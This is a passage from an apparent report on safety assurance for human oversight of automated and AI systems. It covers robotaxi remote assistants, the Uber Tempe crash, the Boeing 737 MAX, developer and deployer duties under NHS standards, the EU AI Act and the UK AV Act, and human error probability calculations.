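Waymo's assistants in the Philippines do not need a US driving licence. The company does review its operators' traffic violation records, according to the Daily Dot. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey objects that road rules vary by location, and argues that assistants who influence cars on US roads should generally meet the same basic requirement as other drivers.

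| What a licence shows | What the assistant's job also requires |
|---|---|
| The holder once passed a test on one state's or country's road rules | Knowing the current rules in every city the fleet serves |
| The holder could control a car from the driver's seat | Judging a scene from camera images, without having watched what led up to it |
| The authorities have not withdrawn the licence | Answering accurately late in a shift, with other cars waiting |

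The senator's staff mention that a few of Motional's assistants have no driving licence because a physical disability prevents them from getting one. This weakens the staff's case, since someone who cannot press a brake pedal may still be able to recognise a school bus and know when traffic must stop for it. A licence tests some abilities that are irrelevant to this job and does not cover all the relevant ones.

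A better argument for licences is that a public authority issues them. Waymo's own training may be more relevant, but Waymo designs it and decides who passes. An independent exam in remote assistance would also keep assessment out of the company's hands, and it could test the skills the job requires.

Koopman argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that contributing even one input to the driving can be enough to make someone a driver, and that Waymo's cars arguably drop to level 2 for a few tens of seconds when they request help. If a court or regulator agreed, remote assistants might legally need a valid driving licence, whatever their ability. Remote drivers should have one in any case, because their work requires the driving skills that the licence tests.

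For remote assistants who only give advice, a local driving licence is a reasonable screening test but weak evidence of competence. A company would give better evidence by showing that each assistant has passed a test on the rules of every area served, using realistic images and a realistic queue. A licence from Michigan, where the assistant in the Austin event worked, would satisfy a rule requiring a US licence, but it would not show that the holder had ever practised identifying a school bus through a robotaxi's cameras.

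## The organisation that deploys and runs the system

Even when a remote assistant has passed a demanding exam, the company decides their shifts, the screen they use and how many cars it puts on the road for them to assist. Managers often make these choices to control costs or grow faster. When a safety case depends on these choices, they become safety conditions, even if nobody has recorded them as such.

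### Ordinary choices with safety consequences

The examples in this table are invented.

| Choice | How it can make a system less safe |
|---|---|
| Staffing | Two people in a ship control room call in sick, and nobody reduces the number of ships the others supervise |
| Shifts | Remote assistants get their hardest queries when the bars close, in the eleventh hour of a shift |
| Production pressure | A launch date arrives before the company has tested its cars in heavy rain, and it launches anyway |
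| Procedures | A checklist takes 20 minutes and the timetable allows five, so staff tick every box at the end |
| Maintenance | A depot is short of technicians and puts off camera calibration for a week |
| Incident reporting | Nurses report a dangerous dose suggestion, hear nothing back and stop reporting |
| Software changes | An overnight update moves a warning to another part of the screen, and nobody tells the day shift |
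| Authority to stop | A dispatcher needs a director's approval to halt the fleet, and the director is on a flight |

Production pressure often works through the other choices. Managers may set a target for cars on the road that the depot can meet only by skipping some calibrations, though they seldom tell staff to skip one. An assessor will not see this in the calibration procedure, and would learn more from the number of overdue calibrations in the busiest week of the year.

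The company can turn most of these choices into limits that somebody can check, such as a minimum number of assistants below which it withdraws cars. The authority to stop needs particular care because people use it when other safeguards have already failed. It has to belong to somebody on duty who does not expect a reprimand for a false alarm.

### Safety management systems and safety culture

A safety management system is the set of standing processes an organisation uses to handle risk. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report on the Tempe crash, divides such a system into four components, which US aviation regulators promote and other industries have adopted. Safety policy sets out methods and responsibilities. Safety risk management involves deciding which risks need new or better controls. Safety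 assurance involves checking whether the controls still work and looking for new risks. Safety promotion covers training and communication.

Suppose a robotaxi company wants each remote assistant to support 60 cars instead of 43. Its safety policy should specify who can approve the change. The company would estimate the effect on waiting times and errors beforehand as part of risk management, then compare the estimate with the logs a month later as part of assurance. Safety promotion would include telling the assistants what the company found.

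An organisation's safety culture is the individual and group values, perceptions, attitudes and competencies that reflect how it approaches safety. It shows most clearly when a rule conflicts with a deadline and no manager is watching.

A company can write a safety management system and introduce it by a set date. Safety culture changes more slowly, as people see what happens to colleagues who admit a mistake or delay a launch. A small team with no formal system may readily stop work when something looks wrong, while supervisors at a large company may ignore an excellent manual. The system and the culture also depend on each other, because reporting achieves little if staff are afraid to report or if nobody has the job of reading the reports.

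Uber's test programme in Tempe had a policy of drug-testing its safety drivers before hiring, at random and after crashes. The driver in the fatal crash had never taken such a test, and supervisors did not request one after the crash. The NTSB ruled out impairment as a factor, so the missing tests did not cause the crash, but they show that a written policy is poor evidence of what a company does.

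### Safe to operate and operated safely

The British armed forces separate the safety of equipment from the safety of the organisation that uses it. In *Autonomy is the answer, what was the question again?*, Spayne, Lacey and colleagues explain how this works in the Royal Navy. Equipment authorities argue in a safety case that a ship or weapon is "safe to operate", and obtain a certificate. Training authorities prepare the crew to "operate safely", and the commanding officer makes sure the crew follow their training and the law.

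Duty holders are senior people above them who are personally accountable for risks to life. The more serious the risk, the more senior the person who must accept it. The Ministry of Defence created this structure after a 2009 review of the loss of a Nimrod aircraft. Civilian driving has a similar division between the car, which needs a roadworthiness certificate, and the driver, who needs a licence.

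The division between equipment and training authorities works when the machine follows its controls and a trained person makes the decisions. An autonomous system takes over some of those decisions. Spayne and colleagues imagine a warship's AI that detects a fire, seals the compartment with engineers inside and removes the oxygen to save the ship. A chief engineer might make the same choice, but would have years of training and would have to answer for it. Equipment authorities cannot assess the AI's choice with their usual software certification, and training authorities are not equipped to examine the data the AI learned from.

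They therefore propose a third category, "safe to operate itself safely", with its own specialists in data and machine learning. Conventional hardware checks would continue, and people who might have to intervene would still need training. Some systems would never qualify, and for those the navy should ask whether it needs autonomy at all. The proposal rests on a literature review and interviews, and the researchers were still validating their assurance model when they wrote.

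The diagnosis is more convincing than the remedy. A third category would usefully give somebody responsibility for the learned software, but the hardest problems often involve all three categories. Spayne and colleagues themselves argue that a ship's autonomy should be adjustable, like a volume control. Each adjustment by the crew would change which decisions the software made and which skills they needed. A remote assistant's one-word answer likewise involves the design of the question, the assistant's judgement and the company's staffing. All three certificates could be in order without anybody having examined how these interact.

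### The Tempe crash

#### The last six seconds

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself at about 45 mph along a lit road in Tempe, Arizona, with one safety driver at the wheel. The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own driving software. Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The NTSB reconstructed what happened next.

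| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 seconds | The safety driver looks down towards a phone |
| 5.6 seconds | The car's sensors detect Herzberg, about 107 metres ahead |
| 3.9 seconds | The car leaves a curve, and an attentive driver would normally have Herzberg in view |
| About 2 seconds | The last chance to stop in time by braking as hard as possible |
| 1.2 seconds | The software determines that a collision is imminent but holds back braking for one second |
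| About 1 second | The safety driver looks up |
| 0.02 seconds | The safety driver begins to steer |

The software classified Herzberg in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it never predicted her path correctly. It also could not predict that a pedestrian away from a crosswalk might cross.

Uber designed the one-second delay to avoid sudden braking for false alarms and to give the safety driver time to take over. After that second, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether, not if it would merely make the impact less severe.

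Drivers in the takeover studies took 2.7 seconds on average to respond to a request, so a driver who first learned of the danger 1.2 seconds before impact could hardly have helped. The design relied on the safety driver to notice a pedestrian earlier, without a signal. According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking in time. This driver had spent about a third of the trip looking down, and a phone had been streaming a television show throughout.

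#### What the company had decided

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. It then introduced a tablet that made recording easier, and it gave both jobs to one person. Uber said this allowed it to run more test cars. The person watching the road now had to look away occasionally to use the tablet.

Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, because the car's radar might interfere with Uber's. Simulations by Volvo suggest that these systems might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

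A camera filmed the safety driver, but supervisors rarely watched such footage, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this driver's recordings. The group had more than 1,000 employees but no formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations also managed safety, but lacked experience in safety management.

Some people at Uber had recognised the hazard of pedestrians jaywalking, which the software could not predict. Safety drivers trained for it on a closed course with motorised dummies that stepped out like jaywalkers.

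Several of these decisions had a reasonable purpose, and the NTSB accepts that a short delay in braking can make technical sense in unfinished software. But each decision made the car depend more on one person's attention, and Uber had nobody whose main job was to consider their combined effect.

#### Findings and consequences

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because the driver was distracted by a personal phone. It listed three contributing failures at Uber: inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its drivers, and a lack of measures against complacency. It attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors were that Herzberg crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and that Arizona did not oversee testing sufficiently. These safety findings do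 not assign legal blame.

The car and its safety driver would have passed both of the usual checks, which in the navy's terms are whether the machine is safe to operate and whether the person can operate it safely. Investigators found no mechanical defect in the car, which met federal standards. The safety driver was licensed, trained and, as far as investigators could tell, not tired.

Uber laid off the safety driver in May 2018, when it closed its Tempe operation. The driver was originally charged with negligent homicide but eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment and was sentenced to three years' supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Defence lawyers said that the driver had been looking at a messaging program used by Uber employees on a work phone, while the show played on a personal phone on the passenger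 seat. If so, one of the company's own tools was part of the distraction. The defence's account conflicts with the NTSB's finding about the personal phone and with the driver's first account to investigators, in which the driver described using the tablet.

The prosecutor declined to charge Uber, seeing "no basis for criminal liability" (Fortune, 2019), and the company settled with Herzberg's family. Uber resumed testing in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. Each car again had two people in it, and Volvo's emergency braking stayed on. A new camera sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor.

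Uber also cut the limit on time in the driver's seat from ten hours a shift to four, with a break after two. Two hours is still long compared with the half hour that Mackworth's participants could watch a dial before their performance dropped, although driving is less monotonous. Any employee could now ask for testing to stop, which is useful but weaker than the authority to stop it. Uber expected to have a complete safety management system by 2024, but in December 2020 it agreed to sell the group to Aurora.

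#### Was it human error?

"Human error" is an accurate description of what happened. The safety driver broke a rule that Uber had taught in the first week of training, and could probably have avoided the crash by watching the road. But the term is less satisfactory as an explanation, because it does not show why the error was likely or how to prevent another.

Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber identified 18 safety drivers who had broken its phone ban, which suggests that the problem was not one unusually careless person. It dismissed nine and retrained nine. There were probably others, because Uber checked infrequently and usually after somebody had reported a possible violation. When Uber relied on one driver's attention, it therefore already knew that some drivers used their phones.

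Replacing the driver would also have left the main weaknesses in place. When Uber later simulated the crash with software from September 2018, the car began braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the collision. Although Uber was testing its own software, the result suggests that better engineering could have saved Herzberg even with an inattentive driver.

Blaming the organisation can also go too far. The NTSB calls the prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", which stretches the term, because participants in the laboratory studies neglected one assigned task while doing another, not while watching television. The safety driver had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode, which may explain why looking away felt safe but does not excuse doing so for a third of the trip.

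The NTSB's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, usefully extended the word "complacency" to Uber, because it had removed the second person from the car when testing seemed to be going well. Any safety case for using a single driver would have needed evidence of how often drivers looked at their phones, and Uber's cameras were already recording it.

### How the law divides the duties

In Tempe, Uber was both developer and deployer. Where these are separate organisations, standards and laws increasingly give each its own duties.

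| Rules | Developer | Deployer | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHS clinical safety standards | DCB0129, version 4.2 | DCB0160, version 3.2 | In use, under review |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Design and instructions, including Article 14 | Article 26 | Not yet applicable |
| Automated Vehicles Act 2024, Great Britain | Authorised self-driving entity | Licensed no-user-in-charge operator | Partly in force, operator licensing still to come |

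#### The NHS standards

DCB0129 requires manufacturers of health software to manage clinical risks, keep safety documentation and appoint a clinical safety officer, as NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains. DCB0160 requires the hospital or other care organisation to assess and manage the risks of putting the software into use. The current versions of both standards date from 2018.

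The two standards are meant to work together. NHS England's *Clinical Safety* says that a supplier's documents must let organisations deploying its product make an informed risk assessment. The documents include a safety case report and a hazard log, which tracks each hazard from detection to monitoring. A hospital can then examine the hazards that depend on its own staff and equipment.

Enforcement is weaker than this suggests. NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* tells developers that following the guidance is legally required, but at present health bodies only have a duty to "have regard" to the standards. Changes to the law mean future versions could require compliance, including from IT suppliers. Participants in 11 focus groups in 2025 said the current compliance mechanisms were insufficient and identified gaps on AI and on monitoring after a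 system is introduced. Consultation on revising both standards closed on 11 September 2026, according to NHS Digital's *Clinical Risk Management*.

#### Article 26

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to follow the developer's instructions for use and monitor the system. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the developer and the authorities. They must also keep the logs under their control for at least six months.

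Article 26 also requires deployers to give overseers the necessary support, which a hospital physician with no senior colleague to call arguably lacks. Where deployers control the input data, they must ensure that it is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. A regulator might decide that a 50-minute-old blood pressure reading fails this test, though Article 26 does not mention delay. The article leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, so it sets no minimum staffing.

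#### The licensed operator in Britain

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* provides for two regulated organisations when a vehicle can make a whole journey with no one on board in charge. An authorised self-driving entity is responsible for how the vehicle drives. A licensed operator has "general responsibility for the detection of, and response to, problems" during the journey. The operator must be of good repute and good financial standing, and capable of doing the job. The operator's tasks include keeping vehicles roadworthy and dealing with breakdowns, according to the UK government's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence*.

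So far the operator licence exists mainly as a power to make regulations. Ministers asked for evidence on its design in December 2025 and had not published a response by 28 July 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026). GreenFleet's *Call for evidence to shape self-driving vehicle framework* mentions plans for a further consultation in the second half of 2026. The UK government aims to bring the full Act into effect in 2027, according to its *Automated Vehicles Act implementation programme*.

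A separate permit scheme for driverless passenger services has been in force since 15 May 2026, so companies can carry passengers before operator licences exist. No company had launched a fully autonomous service anywhere in Europe by October, according to the London Assembly's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026). In London, the government issues the permit but needs the consent of Transport for London. The London Assembly's transport committee wants Transport for London to have full power over permits. The committee heard evidence of disjointed dealings with emergency services, and no convincing plans for protecting a passenger who is assaulted or falls ill. The operator would have to address both problems.

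The UK government's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* asks many of the right questions about operators, including what training remote assistants should have, what hours they should work and how many vehicles each should support. But it also states that remote assistance, including identifying objects, "should not be safety critical", because the driving system keeps final responsibility. The wrong answer about the Austin school bus is a warning against relying on this. A licence that treated such tasks as minor could leave staffing and training too lightly regulated.

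### What falls into the gap

A hazard can still have no owner even when there are two sets of duties. Suppose a company develops a sepsis recommender in a hospital where the drug pumps send their settings directly to the electronic record. The company's engineers consider the risk of outdated readings and correctly conclude that the hospital's data are never more than two minutes old. They record data delay as controlled and close the entry in the hazard log.

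A second hospital buys the recommender. Its nurses type in the pump settings by hand, sometimes an hour late. The hospital's safety officer sees that the supplier has dealt with data delay, so concentrates on training and passwords. Both organisations have assessed the risks, and both may have acted in good faith, but the supplier's assumption about the pumps never reached the person who could have recognised that it was false.

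Other assumptions can get lost in the same way. The last two rows describe Tempe, and the others are invented.

| What one group assumed | What another group did | What could follow |
|---|---|---|
| Staff have trained on the current version | The hospital installs an update on a Sunday night | Staff misread a screen that has changed |
| Technicians recalibrate cameras after any repair | A contractor replaces a bumper from a general manual | The car misjudges distances |
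| The safety driver will brake when the software does not | Uber removes the second person and rarely reviews the video | Nobody brakes |
| The Volvo's own emergency braking is on | Uber switches it off | The car loses a backup |

The Tempe rows show that putting developer and deployer in one company does not close the gap. Uber's engineers and operations staff worked for the same group, yet the engineers' assumption that drivers would be attentive did not lead to routine checks that they were.

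Deployers also need to pass information back to the developer. Nurses may discover that the recommender gives odd advice after a patient returns from surgery, and they may learn to ignore it. Unless somebody tells the developer, other hospitals will have to discover the problem themselves. Article 26 will require deployers to report serious incidents, but if a workaround has prevented any harm, the problem may never count as one.

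A hospital's safety case applies to the version of the software it assessed, so later updates can leave it out of date. NHS England notes that suppliers now improve their products continuously in short cycles. The British government has asked when a change to a vehicle's software should require a new authorisation. For a deployer, a sensible trigger for reassessment is any change, however small technically, that affects what staff see, when the system asks for help or which cases it handles by itself.

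A practical remedy from railway engineering is for the supplier to list "safety-related application conditions", which the railway must meet for the supplier's safety case to hold. In the sepsis example, one condition would be that readings reach the record within two minutes. The hospital would name somebody to check this and switch the recommender off if the condition was not met.

Developers could use such lists to pass their own responsibilities on to the deployer. A list might require a clinician to verify every output, for example, which may be impossible with 40 patients on the ward. A deployer must be able to reject a condition its staff cannot meet, and the developer then has to redesign the product or accept that it is unsuitable for that hospital.

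### Evidence of a sound safety culture

The NTSB's finding on Uber shows how difficult it is to observe a safety culture. The investigators attributed the company's poor oversight and risk assessment to an inadequate safety culture, but their argument is partly circular because much of their evidence for that culture was the poor oversight and risk assessment. The same facts would fit a company whose staff cared about safety but had nobody with the time and experience to manage it.

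#### Audits

An auditor who visited Uber's Tempe centre in early 2018 could have recorded many good signs. The company had banned phones and set penalties for using them. Training lasted at least three weeks and included a written test and a driving test. Every vehicle operator had a camera pointed at them.

The number of hours of video that supervisors had watched that month would have been more revealing, but Uber kept records only of the checks that found a violation. An auditor would have seen 18 violations without knowing whether they came from 20 checks or 2,000. After the crash, an external review recommended periodic unannounced checks.

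The safety driver's file was no more informative. It contained no reprimand, and no colleague had ever reported a problem. In late 2017, Uber had rewarded the driver's overall performance based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative, none of which directly measured attention to the road.

#### Surveys

Questionnaires can show whether staff feel able to report a mistake, which documents cannot. However, staff who fear their managers may doubt that a survey is anonymous, and those who resigned in frustration will not receive it. Averages can also hide the group that matters most. If 90 staff on the day shift say they would stop an unsafe car and ten on the night shift say they would not, the company can report a reassuring average of 90%.

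#### Reporting rates

Few incident reports can mean that little goes wrong or that people don't report what does. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), Amy Edmondson compared eight hospital units and found more recorded medication errors where nurses rated their managers and teamwork more highly, probably because staff in those units were more willing to discuss errors. A manager who rewards units for having few reports may therefore be rewarding them for not reporting errors.

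Other counts have the same weakness. California required companies to report how often their test cars' driving systems disengaged. The NTSB notes criticism that a company could lower this figure by letting its software keep driving longer in doubtful situations, which might increase the danger. A cautious company whose software hands control back to the driver early would look worse.

#### Better evidence

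Reports are more useful when the organisation can compare them with an independent record. Suppose it estimates from a random sample of remote-assistance logs that assistants give 200 wrong answers a month, but they report only ten, or 5%. A year later they report 60 a month, and the estimate from the logs is still 200. The organisation is no more dangerous than before, and its staff have become much more open about errors. Someone who saw only the number of reports might conclude that safety had become six times worse.

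An assessor can also learn from decisions that cost the company money, by asking when it last suspended a service or postponed a launch because somebody raised a concern, how long the decision took, and what happened to that person's career. The company could pick flattering examples, so the assessor should choose some concerns at random from the records and trace what happened to each.

Such evidence makes a sound safety culture more plausible but does not prove it, and a new manager or a bad financial quarter can quickly change that culture. A safety case is therefore stronger when it describes particular practices that an outsider can check than when it claims that "the company has a strong safety culture". For example, an outsider can check a log to confirm that "supervisors review two randomly chosen hours of video per driver each month".

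## Testing and quantifying claims about human performance

The claim that an operator will notice a fault and correct it is a prediction about behaviour. Engineers can test it much as they would test a brake, once they have worded it so that a test could prove it wrong. A log showing that supervisors watched video of a driver is usually not enough, because the safety case also depends on the driver braking in time.

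### Making a claim testable

Many claims about oversight are too vague to test. Almost any arrangement would satisfy a typical definition of "human in the loop", which asks only for "human input in the algorithmic decision-making process at some level". *Humanwashing* (2026) quotes this definition and dismisses it as practically meaningless.

A testable claim specifies five things. The table gives an invented example for the sepsis recommender.

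| Element | Example |
|---|---|
| Task | Reject a suggestion to withhold vasopressors from a patient whose blood pressure is below the unit's limit |
| Conditions | Night shift, one junior physician for 12 patients, a senior colleague on call |
| Time limit | Ten minutes from when the suggestion appears |
| Success criterion | Physicians reject at least 95% of such suggestions, and no more than 1% of correct ones |
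| Population | Every junior physician on the rota, including those who joined this month |

Each line rules out an easy way of passing the test. Without the limit on rejecting correct suggestions, a physician who rejected every suggestion would get a perfect score. The hospital could also run the test when it was quiet if the conditions weren't specified. If the population weren't specified, it could test only its best volunteers.

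### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing tested pilots' responses before the 737 MAX entered service, but under easier conditions than some crews later faced. Two of the aircraft crashed shortly after take-off, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board.

The aircraft had an automatic function called MCAS. If a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the stabilizer, a control surface on the tail, to push the nose down. On both flights a sensor gave a false reading. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the false reading persisted, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

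NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) examines how Boeing had assessed this hazard. Boeing made four assumptions about pilots, in line with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA):

- They would readily recognise an unwanted movement and could counter it with the normal controls.
- They would not need exceptional skill or strength.
- They would act immediately to relieve the extra force on the controls.
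- They would follow the procedure they had memorised.

Boeing therefore rated the hazard "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic".

In the simulator, Boeing moved the stabilizer directly and did not simulate the faulty sensor. The test pilots felt the nose drop and the controls grow heavy. In the accidents, the false sensor reading that led to the stabilizer movement also made the captain's control column shake, which warns of a stall, and triggered alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Neither Boeing's analysis nor its tests covered how these signals together would affect a crew's choice of procedure.

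Real crews responded differently. A different crew had met the same fault on the Indonesian aircraft's previous flight, eventually switched off the stabilizer's electric control and landed safely. The next crew faced more than 20 nose-down movements in six minutes and did not fully counter the last few. The Ethiopian crew also seem to have switched off the electric control, but the stabilizer was still set nose-down, so they had to keep pulling back to stay level. The control was apparently back on shortly before impact, and the aircraft began to pitch down after another automatic movement.

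When the NTSB announced the report, it stressed that it had not analysed the pilots' actions, which it left to the accident investigations. The report shows that Boeing had no evidence about the situation that mattered most, but it does not prove that a fuller simulation would have predicted the crashes. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider every alert a failure can cause, and that the FAA develop validated ways to test assumptions about pilots. A joint study by the FAA and industry had pointed out in 2002 that such methods were lacking.

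### Six sources of evidence

Regulators outside aviation want this kind of evidence too. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop with six British regulatory and assurance bodies, including those for nuclear power, railways and shipping. Participants wanted evidence that operators can intervene effectively, along with simulations, physical tests and real-world trials.

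The table lists the main sources of evidence, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Source | What it adds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Expert judgement | Senior physicians estimate how often a colleague would spot the error | They may picture a colleague on a good day |
| Task analysis | A list of what the physician must see, know and do | It gives no failure rate |
| Human reliability analysis | A probability of failure, adjusted for conditions | The numbers often come from another industry |
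| Simulator trials | Observed catches and misses, including of errors too dangerous to stage on a ward | Participants know that researchers are watching |
| Supervised use | Behaviour with real patients while a second person checks | The second person may change that behaviour |
| In-service data | Performance in ordinary work | Errors that nobody noticed may leave no record |

The order is not strict, because a simulator trial with 300 dangerous suggestions shows more about how well physicians catch them than a year of service in which only two occurred.

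Data from supervised use also need careful interpretation. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) discuss the reports that companies file when a safety driver takes over a test car. Simulations by Google and Waymo suggested that only about one in five interventions initiated by the drivers had prevented a collision. Drivers differ in how readily they intervene, and may intervene less as they come to trust the car. A fall in interventions could therefore mean that the software has improved or that drivers are paying less attention.

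### HAIKU's questions and diagrams

HAIKU, a European aviation research project, developed a form of task analysis for people who work with AI. *A Human Centric Design Approach for Future Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (Kirwan, Venditti and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates the method on an assistant for airport control towers. The assistant suggests the order in which aircraft should use a single runway and updates that order when, for example, an approaching aircraft speeds up.

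The review team consists of a human-factors specialist, the design's owner, at least one working controller and at least one AI developer. They answer 160 questions on topics such as displays, trust and AI failure, marking each one yes, no, not relevant or too early to judge. An unmet requirement leads to a design change.

The team then draws an operations sequence diagram, which shows what the human and the AI each do and work out, moment by moment. At each step, the team looks for ways the arrangement could fail, for which it can use STPA, HAZOP or SHELL. HAZOP is a structured search for deviations from the intended operation. SHELL examines procedures, equipment, surroundings and people, and how these interact.

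For the tower assistant, SHELL revealed several problems:

- If the connection to the screen fails, the controller goes on seeing an old sequence, so the screen has to show the connection's status.
- Unannounced flights from a flying school do not enter the sequence automatically.
- A controller who takes over in the middle of a change has to understand the new order at once, so the handover checklist should include a briefing on the assistant.

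Each analysis usually takes one to five days and can start from an early mock-up, so a team can do it before investing heavily in a design. By 2024 the project had applied the method to two cases, and Kirwan and colleagues report that designers and users welcomed the resulting changes.

The method is much better at finding problems than at showing that people will cope with them. One question is whether the controller can tell when an alert has been resolved. The team answered yes, but noted that some participants in the first trial had missed the arrows that signal this. A safety case would need to include how many participants missed them and what happened next.

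### A human error probability, step by step

A human error probability is the estimated chance that a person fails at a defined task under defined conditions. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, divides human reliability analysis into three phases, in which analysts identify possible errors, build them into a model of the overall risk, and estimate their probabilities.

SPAR-H, a method for American nuclear plants, covers only the last phase. *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) explains its five steps. This example applies them to a junior physician who must notice that a suggested dose is based on 50-minute-old readings and then correct the order. The multipliers come from the 2005 SPAR-H manual, and the ratings are illustrative.

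1. **Classify the task.** SPAR-H separates diagnosis, which covers all the thinking, from action. The basic error probabilities are 0.01 for diagnosis and 0.001 for action. This task includes both.
2. **Rate eight factors.** They are available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, equipment and displays, fitness for duty, and work processes. A factor keeps its normal value of 1 unless the analyst has evidence that it matters here. The screen presents old readings as if they were current, which counts as misleading and multiplies the diagnosis error by 50. The physician is exhausted, which multiplies both errors by 5.
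3. **Calculate.** For action, 0.001 × 5 = 0.005. For diagnosis, 0.01 × 50 × 5 = 2.5, which cannot be a probability, so the analyst applies a correction.
4. **Consider dependence.** If the task follows an earlier failure, the analyst asks whether the same misunderstanding could cause both, and raises the probability if so.
5. **Check the lower limit.** Whaley and colleagues suggest that no single probability should fall below 0.00001.

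With N as the basic probability and F as the product of the multipliers, the correction in the third step is:

corrected probability = N × F ÷ (N × (F − 1) + 1)

This gives 2.5 ÷ 3.49, or about 0.72. The physician fails if either the diagnosis or the action fails, so the probability of failure is 0.72 + 0.005 − (0.72 × 0.005), which is still about 0.72.

If the screen clearly shows the age of the readings, the multiplier of 50 no longer applies. The probability of a diagnosis error falls to 5%, and the total error probability to about 5.5%. Nobody should take the 72% literally, but the comparison suggests that redesigning the screen would help far more than letting the physician rest, which would only reduce the total to about 50%.

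Suppose the hospital also asks a nurse to check each order, and that a nurse working independently would miss 5% of such errors. With the better screen, both would fail in about 0.3% of cases (0.055 × 0.05). Under SPAR-H's rule for high dependence, however, the nurse's chance of missing an error that the physician has missed is (1 + 0.05) ÷ 2, or 52.5%. Both would then fail in about 2.9% of cases, roughly ten times as many. Whaley and colleagues consider dependence likely if the two know and trust each other and the checker does not have to fill in a form.

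The lower limit exists because rare events that nobody modelled eventually dominate. Whaley and colleagues point out that a man in his forties has about a one-in-a-million chance per hour of dying of a heart attack, so it makes little sense to claim that operator error is rarer than that.

#### Does it work for supervising AI?

SPAR-H's numbers may not transfer well to overseeing AI systems. Its basic error rate for actions reflects simple tasks like pressing a button or turning a dial. Boring and Blackman explain that its multipliers typically represent normal, degraded and severely degraded performance. Nuclear operators usually respond to alarms and follow written procedures, whereas an AI system can give a wrong answer without any warning.

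None of the eight factors directly represents how reliable the AI has been, although people check a consistently reliable AI less. The closest is fitness for duty, which covers overconfidence and boredom as well as illness and fatigue. However, its single multiplier of 5 for "degraded" fitness cannot distinguish the first hour of a watch from the sixth.

When several teams of analysts used the same methods to predict how reactor crews would perform in simulated emergencies, their estimates sometimes differed widely.

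IDHEAS-ECA, a newer method from NRC, may suit AI supervision better. It separately models detection, understanding, decision-making, action and coordination between teams, so an analyst could distinguish a physician who never noticed a bad suggestion from one who noticed it but followed it anyway. The method still needs sound data on how conditions change each error probability, and NRC has funded Pacific Northwest National Laboratory to evaluate the technical basis for these adjustments.

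Researchers are also bringing the two fields together. *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (2025), for example, covers human reliability assessment, AI and models of human performance. For now, the methods seem more useful for comparing designs and deciding what to test than for supplying the final number in a safety case for AI supervision.

### When does oversight reduce errors?

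A measured rate of catching errors does not settle whether oversight helps, as with the radiologist who corrected 15 errors but introduced 25. Let:

- e be the share of the AI's outputs that are wrong
- d be the share of those errors that the person detects and corrects
- f be the share of correct outputs that the person wrongly overrides.

The errors left after oversight are those the person missed plus those the person introduced:

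remaining error = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

Suppose an AI makes 10,000 recommendations and gets 2% of them wrong. A person who corrects 60% of the 200 errors leaves 80. If the same person wrongly overrides 1% of the 9,800 correct recommendations, that adds 98 errors, for a total of 178, or about 1.8%, which is slightly better than no oversight. If the person wrongly overrides 2%, the total is 276, or about 2.8%, which is worse than no oversight.

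To find the break-even point, set the remaining error equal to e:

e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f = e

(1 − e)f = ed

f = ed ÷ (1 − e)

With e = 0.02 and d = 0.6, this gives 0.012 ÷ 0.98, or about 1.2%, so the person must wrongly override fewer than about one in 80 correct outputs. This limit falls as the AI improves, as the table shows for a person who still corrects 60% of its errors.

| AI error rate | Highest rate of wrong overrides at which oversight breaks even |
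|---|---|
| 10% | 6.7% |
| 2% | 1.2% |
| 0.5% | 0.3% |
| 0.1% | 0.06% |

This arithmetic helps explain why Vaccaro and colleagues found that combinations of people and AI did worst when the AI alone outperformed the people.

The formula counts every error equally, which is often wrong in safety work. If missing a dangerous dose does ten times as much harm as wrongly rejecting a good one, the break-even rate in the example rises from 1.2% to about 12%. A deployer who uses such weights to defend oversight has to state them. The deployer can also lower f, for example by requiring a second opinion before anyone overrides the AI.

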